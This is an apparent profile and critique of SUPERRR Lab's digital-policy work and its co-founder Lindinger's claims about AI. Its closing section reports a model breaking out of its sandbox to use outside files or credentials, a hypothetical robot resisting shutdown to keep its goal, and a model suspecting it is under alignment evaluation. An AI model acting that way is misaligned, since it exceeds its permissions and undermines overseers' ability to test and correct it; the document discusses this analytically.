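The federal grant paid for the Forum Digitale Fairness, which deals with online consumer protection. In spring 2025, SUPERRR held a fair where other consumer and anti-discrimination groups could present themselves, followed by three discussion evenings. The first was about deceptive design, meaning interfaces that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. The second was about advertising and market practices, and the third covered cases where consumer law and anti-discrimination law overlap, which fits SUPERRR's view of digital policy as social policy.

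The project produced a short policy paper with six ideas for an internet centred on people, and a zine (a small self-published magazine) addressed directly to consumers, called *Don't blame yourself – claim your rights*. The zine's title is close to the project's overall argument that people should not have to make up for bad design by being more careful.

SUPERRR also worked with child protection organisations on a position paper about technical age checks. It submitted its analysis to the EU's consultation on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. It gave a talk on the subject with the Kinderschutzbund, the German child protection association, at the re:publica conference in 2025.

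### Imagining other futures

Many of SUPERRR's programmes try to help people imagine a different future before they argue about policy. Its first fellowship, The New New, supported projects such as *Beyond the Green*, a journalistic experiment on how large construction projects affect people's lives and land. The fellowship ended in October 2021 with an online event. SUPERRR's Feminist Tech Fellowship and Risktakers Fellowship also supported individuals with unusual ideas.

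Muslim Futures was a longer project that ended with an issue of *Ding*, a magazine about the internet. Ouassima Laabich wrote the editorial. SUPERRR Lab's *Muslim Futures* describes the magazine as an archive, made with artists and theorists, about who decides what is remembered. It offers few policy proposals and isn't meant to. SUPERRR values it because it lets people whom others usually discuss as a problem describe the future they want.

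For this project, Lindinger wrote a piece with Laabich and Fatima El-Tayeb on archiving futures and the politics of archives, listed in Ding's *A magazine about the Internet and things*. An earlier article from the project, SUPERRR Lab's *Olds and News*, draws explicitly on her archaeological training. Archaeologists know that later generations see only what people kept and how they labelled it, and Lindinger had dealt with labelling herself when she built the Sudan database. She was also one of six curators of an issue of *Ding* that SUPERRR produced with the Goethe-Institut.

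The political imagination toolkit is mainly the work of Salih Gürkan Çakar, who came to SUPERRR on a scholarship. The toolkit grew out of a pilot programme that began in 2024, and it appeared in early 2025. SUPERRR Lab's *Futures Literacy Toolkit* describes it as a loose collection of analytical methods, physical and visual exercises and short introductions to concepts, with contributions from colleagues at SUPERRR and a team called Futures Probes. The artist and designer Mushon Zer-Aviv ran a related workshop where 40 participants invented smartphone screenshots from the future. Making up a news alert or message requires deciding exactly what has changed and who would be writing about it. Participants then worked out how to get closer to the political realities they had imagined.

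It is hard to establish whether such exercises change policy. SUPERRR reports attendance and what participants made, but has published no comparison of what they did before and after. Lindinger nevertheless regards this "futures literacy" as the organisation's strategic goal.

Lindinger's more conventional research includes an expert report on how recruitment software affects equality in the labour market. She wrote it with Kloiber and Lorena Jaume-Palasi for the federal government's third report on gender equality.

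### Three legislative matters

The lobby register lists three matters on which SUPERRR tried to influence federal law.

The first was health data. Two bills from 2023 were meant to speed up digitalisation in healthcare and make patients' data more available for research. SUPERRR asked that patients be able to manage and protect their data with reasonable effort and keep control over how others use it, and that the technical systems be secure enough for such sensitive information. It also published "Trust cannot be decreed" (title translated), an open letter from civil society and researchers. Parliament passed both bills in December 2023. People with statutory health insurance now get an electronic patient record unless they object.

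In April 2023, the justice ministry published an outline for a law that would make it easier for victims of digital violence to enforce their rights. SUPERRR responded in May. It wanted a clear definition of digital violence, because the scope of the law depended on it, and it preferred more counselling and support for victims to wider powers of surveillance and data retention. The feminist method visibly shaped this position, since support reaches people who cannot afford a lawsuit, and marginalised groups often have reason to fear surveillance. But a woman harassed by an anonymous account may need the owner's name before she can go to court, and counsellors cannot provide it. The governing coalition broke up in November 2024 without having passed the law.

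SUPERRR took its hardest line on the security package of 2024, two bills that tightened the rules on surveillance and asylum. According to the Bundestag register, SUPERRR proposed no amendments and recommended rejecting the whole package. The Bundestag amended and passed both bills that October, and the one on internal security and asylum became law. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, refused consent to the counter-terrorism bill, mainly because conservative-led states thought it was too weak.

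## What Lindinger says about AI, and how it holds up

Lindinger's best-known statement on AI is her 2025 essay "KI und das Unwahrscheinliche" ("AI and Unlikelihood"). She wrote it to explain why SUPERRR politely declines most AI-related invitations, such as requests for workshops on feminist AI and offers of coaching in prompt writing. She felt that AI was crowding out equally important subjects and hoped to address it once and move on, but the essay's success on LinkedIn kept her talking about it. George Anadiotis interviewed her about the essay for "Pragmatic AI adoption: from futurism to futuring", which Orchestrate all the Things published in October 2025 and HackerNoon reposted.

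Her objection is partly moral. HOLO's *Feminism Will Not Be Automated* (2025) quotes her, probably from the essay, as saying that feminism obliges people to work on themselves as well as the world, and that "to outsource this work to AI is to shirk responsibility". She also wrote that SUPERRR wants its members to be "good ancestors" and that "opting out is the first step of resistance". Her other arguments are about what AI does and whom it harms, and many can be tested.

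### One word for many methods

Lindinger thinks the word "AI" causes much of the confusion. HackerNoon illustrates her point with a thought experiment from *AI Snake Oil*, a book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. If "vehicle" were the only word for bicycles, trains, cars and aeroplanes, people could not describe most traffic problems, let alone solve them. "AI" likewise covers some methods that are useful and well researched, and others whose effects are hard to predict. Lindinger has used machine learning herself and says she is "not against the mathematics behind it".

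SUPERRR's *AI Myths*, a post based on an event where Lindinger spoke, recommends naming the specific method being discussed. This is practical advice, because a city council debating whether to "use AI" might mean software that reads scanned forms or a chatbot that advises people on benefits. Staff can check the software's output against the paper form, but a wrong answer from the chatbot may cost someone money before anyone notices.

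Newer models have made this advice less complete. SUPERRR gives the example that large language models, which generate text, are completely different from models that recognise printed characters. A single general-purpose model can now do both, as well as translate and write code. To know what it is buying, the council therefore has to name the use as well as the method.

### Hype and present harm

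Lindinger argues that hype lets companies make grand claims about the benefits of AI without facing the harm it already does. If AI might cure cancer or give everyone a free education, objections to a new data centre look petty. The harms she lists include damage to the climate, the hidden labour of data workers, large-scale breaches of copyright, and bias in which languages and whose knowledge count as valuable. She told HackerNoon that executives' enthusiasm for AI is like the craze for Labubu dolls, and when sellers try to rush her, she suspects they have something to hide.

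SUPERRR argues that efficiency gains will not solve AI's energy problem because new uses will absorb them. AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, constantly send data from phones to data centres because the models are too large to run on the phone. SUPERRR asks whether anyone needs that whole chain, possibly with a nuclear power plant at the end, to book a restaurant table. The scale of construction supports its view of total consumption. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports the future spending commitments of five American companies. The sum includes some unrelated items and measures money, not electricity, but companies that expected demand for computing to shrink would not commit so much.

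These harms are real whether or not AI delivers what its makers promise. Lindinger also claims that it mostly does not deliver, and the evidence on that is more divided.

### Have the gains arrived?

In her interview with BMZ Digital.Global, before the 2025 signing of the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI, Lindinger called many promises of the AI boom "completely exaggerated". She said the promised efficiency gains were not appearing, "in fact, quite the opposite". When the interviewer cited a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 people in which women used AI significantly less than men, Lindinger joked that this might be a sign of rationality. She then gave serious reasons: people mostly encounter AI at work, fewer women are employed, and poverty cuts more women off from digital technology.

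A report from the MIT Media Lab seems to support her. It found that 95% of organisations saw no measurable return on their investment in generative AI. According to HackerNoon, critics consider its method flawed and its evidence inconclusive. They add that it covered only proof-of-concept projects, from which nobody should expect a high return. Some organisations may also have had returns they could not measure. For example, a company that tries out a customer-service chatbot for six months cannot measure the time saved if it never recorded how long its staff took before.

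The consultancy McKinsey got a more favourable result in 2025. More of the people it surveyed than in early 2024 said that generative AI had raised revenue and cut costs in the business units using it. But Talisman, a newsletter writer who collects such figures, cites a McKinsey finding that 80% of firms saw no effect on their overall profits. Both results can be true, since a customer-service department can save money without visibly changing a large company's profits. Talisman also cites a February 2026 study of 5,937 executives by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, in which 89% of firms reported no effect of AI on productivity over three years.

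Lindinger was therefore right that most companies had not seen the gains they were promised. "Quite the opposite" is harder to defend, because the surveys mostly show no effect rather than a loss. On Talisman's list, the best evidence for a loss is a 2025 randomised trial by the research organisation METR, in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools. The tools have since become much better.

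Some of the heaviest users of AI now report large gains on particular tasks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). A month later, its chief called AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). These companies sell AI and have an interest in good news, but their experience also shows how a tool can do a lot of work before the organisation as a whole gets faster.

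### Do models only reproduce the past?

Lindinger told BMZ Digital.Global that training data are "nothing more than archives of past decisions", from which the technology is supposed to abstract. She said society is a bad teacher and cannot expect its pupil to do better. In its post, SUPERRR makes the stronger claim that a model trained on historical data "by definition" reproduces the past. The post has no named author, so the wording may not be Lindinger's.

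Her argument is sound for the kind of system she had in mind. A model that learns from a company's old hiring decisions has no information about the good candidates the company turned away. If managers used to reject mothers, the data will make mothers look like poor candidates, and more data from the same managers will not correct the error.

The claim is wrong as a statement about all models, because some have helped find answers that no archive contained. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. By July, mathematicians had a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, found with Anthropic's model Fable. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture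 counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

They were not isolated cases. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The analysis found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

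Hiring differs from mathematics in how answers can be checked. A proof is correct or not, whatever earlier mathematicians believed, so developers can let a model attempt a problem many times and reward the attempts that pass a test. The model then learns from something other than human examples. Hiring has no such test for who would have been a good employee, and past decisions are often the only standard available. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Two of them wrote the book with the vehicle example, and they now call AI transformative while arguing that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects.

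SUPERRR's post adds that fresh training data will not help, because so much new content is AI slop, meaning text, images or music made quickly and usually badly with AI. It says that at least a quarter of the content uploaded to TikTok by the summer of 2025 was partly AI-generated, and that large language models had translated 57% of the content on the internet. The second figure is almost certainly a misreading. It seems to come from Thompson and colleagues (2024), *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, which covers only sentences that already had translations, not the whole internet, and looks at machine translation in general, not specifically at large language models.

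### "What for?" and SUPERRR's own rule

Lindinger's main question about AI is "what for?", which she also asked about openness. She thinks fear of missing out is a bad basis for decisions, and that an organisation should ask what it wants before it asks what it has to do. The consultant Paul Ferguson, quoted in HackerNoon, makes a similar distinction between companies that start with the technology and look for a use and those that start with a problem and ask whether AI would help.

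At SUPERRR, her answer is that AI is acceptable only for secondary functions. Translation shows where the line runs:

- Staff may use AI to get a quick idea of what a foreign-language text is about.
- For translations that SUPERRR publishes, it hires professionals. It also leaves original research, art and other content to people.
- Partners' data must not go into applications when SUPERRR does not know what happens to the data. Lindinger called the idea "sheer horror".

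"Opting out" is therefore slightly misleading, since translating with AI uses generative AI even when nobody publishes the result. Her practical reason for the second rule is that language models put back terms that SUPERRR deliberately avoids. Someone then has to edit the text, which she finds takes more work than hiring a skilled translator. HackerNoon connects this with "workslop", a term coined by researchers at Stanford and the company BetterUp for careless AI-generated work that the recipient has to interpret, correct or redo.

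She gives no figures for the editing time, which will vary with the model, the instructions and the text. The rule on partners' data has a firmer basis because it does not depend on the quality of the translation, but it would not exclude a model running on SUPERRR's own computers, where the data would not have to leave the office.

The rule also suits an organisation that can pay translators. In the Goethe-Institut interview *Digital platforms are a two-edged sword*, from about 2023, Lindinger showed more sympathy for people who would lose too much by opting out. She said that users from marginalised groups suffered most from the changes at Twitter, but that many stayed because they could hardly rebuild their audiences elsewhere. She also warned that her own proposals for platforms might make things worse for people whose circumstances she did not know. A volunteer-run refugee group might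 likewise find it hard to give up AI translation if the alternative is no translation.

Lindinger is wary of "AI literacy", the idea that people should know enough about AI to judge it for themselves. She says people would first have to recognise whether they are using AI, and what kind, which providers often make difficult. Employees then have to make up for the providers' lack of accountability, which she thinks is "setting them up to lose". She would prefer labels showing what type of automation a tool uses and how much, and she also wants people to learn basic statistics and probability. However, a label cannot show whether a particular answer is correct, so users would still have to judge that themselves.

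Lindinger would rather leave AI literacy to others and work on futures literacy. She thinks hardly anyone can now picture a future without AI, and she wants people to know that "you can make the decision".

According to HackerNoon, she also thinks protecting children online is an urgent subject unrelated to AI. That separation has not held up. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion. Many of her questions about platforms, such as which safeguards they need and whose interests their design serves, now apply to chatbots as well.

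### How to contest a decision made by AI

Lindinger made her most concrete proposals in the ministry interview. She would begin by finding out where AI could do great harm, either because it affects many people or because the people it affects already face discrimination. She said that discrimination by AI breaches fundamental rights and that people should stop calling it an ethical problem. She wanted companies to disclose the data behind their models, for example to auditors, and audits to be compulsory wherever discrimination is common. She also said people should be able to object to an automated decision with reasonable effort or pass the case to an organisation that represents them.

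Suppose a company shortlists job applicants with software trained on its past hiring decisions, and the software rejects a woman who spent three years caring for her father. Recruitment would meet both of Lindinger's tests for potential harm, so the software would need an audit.

The auditor finds that the software shortlisted 60 of 300 men (20%) and 20 of 200 women (10%). This gap alone proves little, because the men might have had more relevant experience. The auditor therefore runs the same CVs through the software with and without a career break, and the scores drop whenever there is a break. The software learned this pattern from training data in which the company had rarely hired applicants with career breaks, most of whom were women.

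The woman can now rely on Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, which also covers rules that look neutral but put women at a particular disadvantage without good reason. She objects, and an employee has to reconsider her application. If she has no time to pursue the case, an anti-discrimination organisation pursues it for her and looks for other applicants with the same experience.

The audit matters most here. Without it, the woman would know only that she had been unsuccessful, and might not even know that the company used software. Disclosure helps explain the result, but a list of training data would rarely show why a model rejected a particular person. The files also contain other applicants' private information, so giving auditors access would be safer than publishing them.

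Some of this protection already exists. EU data protection law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, though an employer may argue that this right does not apply when a recruiter formally approves the software's list. The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, but the duties for such systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Lindinger's proposal to let organisations take over a case would make the biggest difference for people with little time or money.

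She does not expect these measures to produce an AI system free of discrimination, because people are not free of it either. She thinks the best remedy, and perhaps the only effective one, is a fairer society. She also wants regulators to look at how companies make AI, including how they treat data workers and whether they have the right to use their training data.

### The library sessions

In January 2026 SUPERRR took its arguments to a public library in the Berlin district of Pankow, in a series called "AI: Power, Myths, Misconceptions". Lindinger spoke at the first event with Kloiber and Katharina Mosene of the feminist network netzforma*. According to Rausgegangen's event listing *KI*, the organisers wanted to examine common claims such as "Everyone is using AI" and "Soon AI will be more intelligent than humans". In Publix's *The AI Hype Is Not A Niche Topic*, someone from SUPERRR explained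 the interest in libraries by saying that if the big AI companies have their way, people will soon get their knowledge from chatbots instead.

About 50 people came to the third session, on what AI cannot know about people. A colleague of Lindinger's who spoke there described it in the newsletter Distillations/Constellations' *AI myths and AI slop* (2026) and in a nearly identical post, SUPERRR's *AI*. The audience was more critical of AI than the colleague had expected, though people who attend a discussion of AI on a freezing evening are not typical of the public. Some had attended all three sessions and asked where they would meet next. One man said the problems they were discussing sounded like social problems, which technology could not solve. Lindinger had told the Goethe-Institut much the same about platforms.

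Another visitor asked about the constitution Anthropic had published for its model Claude. The colleague, not Lindinger, answered that a constitution for a tech product was "a fantastic example of myth creation", because it suggests that the product has rights and as much influence as a country. This is a fair point about the name, but Anthropic also uses the document in training to set out how it wants the model to behave. The colleague did not address whether that makes the model safer.

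The colleague also cited MIT's 95% figure without mentioning that it is disputed, and attributed it to slop. But in the same post, the colleague accepted that AI built for a specific purpose can be very useful, for example in quick translation, accessibility and some programming.

SUPERRR went on to hold 14 sessions in libraries across Berlin and collected the most common myths in a 22-page zine, SUPERRR's *Taking a Look at the most common AI myths & debunking them* (2026). It has eight chapters, each on one myth:

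1. There is a single AI.
2. Its resource needs won't be a problem for long.
3. AI can tell us about the future.
4. AI is a well-oiled machine.
5. AI will take our jobs.
6. Get on board with AI, or you'll be left behind.
7. AI will make us immortal.
8. AI will become our overlord.

Calling the fifth a myth is premature. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (November 2026) in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

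### Overlords and the loss of control

Lindinger had something close to the idea of AI as an overlord in mind when she told HackerNoon that conversations about AI in general become "Terminator all the way down". She said that once people stop talking about specific applications, they start to imagine an all-powerful machine. SUPERRR made a related point in its post on the January event, writing that "AI" dreams, deceives and understands about as much as a vacuum cleaner does. Lindinger told BMZ Digital.Global that people use technology for a purpose and that "it does not act on its own". She was answering a question about disinformation, though, not about whether people might lose control of AI.

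Researchers who worry about that need not assume that a machine has feelings or wants power for its own sake. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because then it could not fetch the coffee. These researchers worry that a very capable system could pursue a badly chosen goal in ways its makers did not foresee and could not stop.

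Tests of current models give this argument some support. Help Net Security (November 2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's earlier model, Mythos 5, used files or credentials from outside the closed environment it was supposed to work in in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had weakened the environment on purpose, and it rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the new model as low. The results show that a model can take steps its developers did not want, which makes the vacuum cleaner a poor comparison, but they do not show that AI is about to escape human control.

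Lindinger has not answered this argument in her interviews or in the published quotations from her essay. Her objection to vague talk about "AI" does not apply to it, because the tests concern named models and specific actions. She could reply that people decide which systems to build and what access to give them, and should answer for the consequences. Most researchers who worry about loss of control would agree, and many want compulsory testing too. But auditing for this risk would be harder than auditing hiring software for bias, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.
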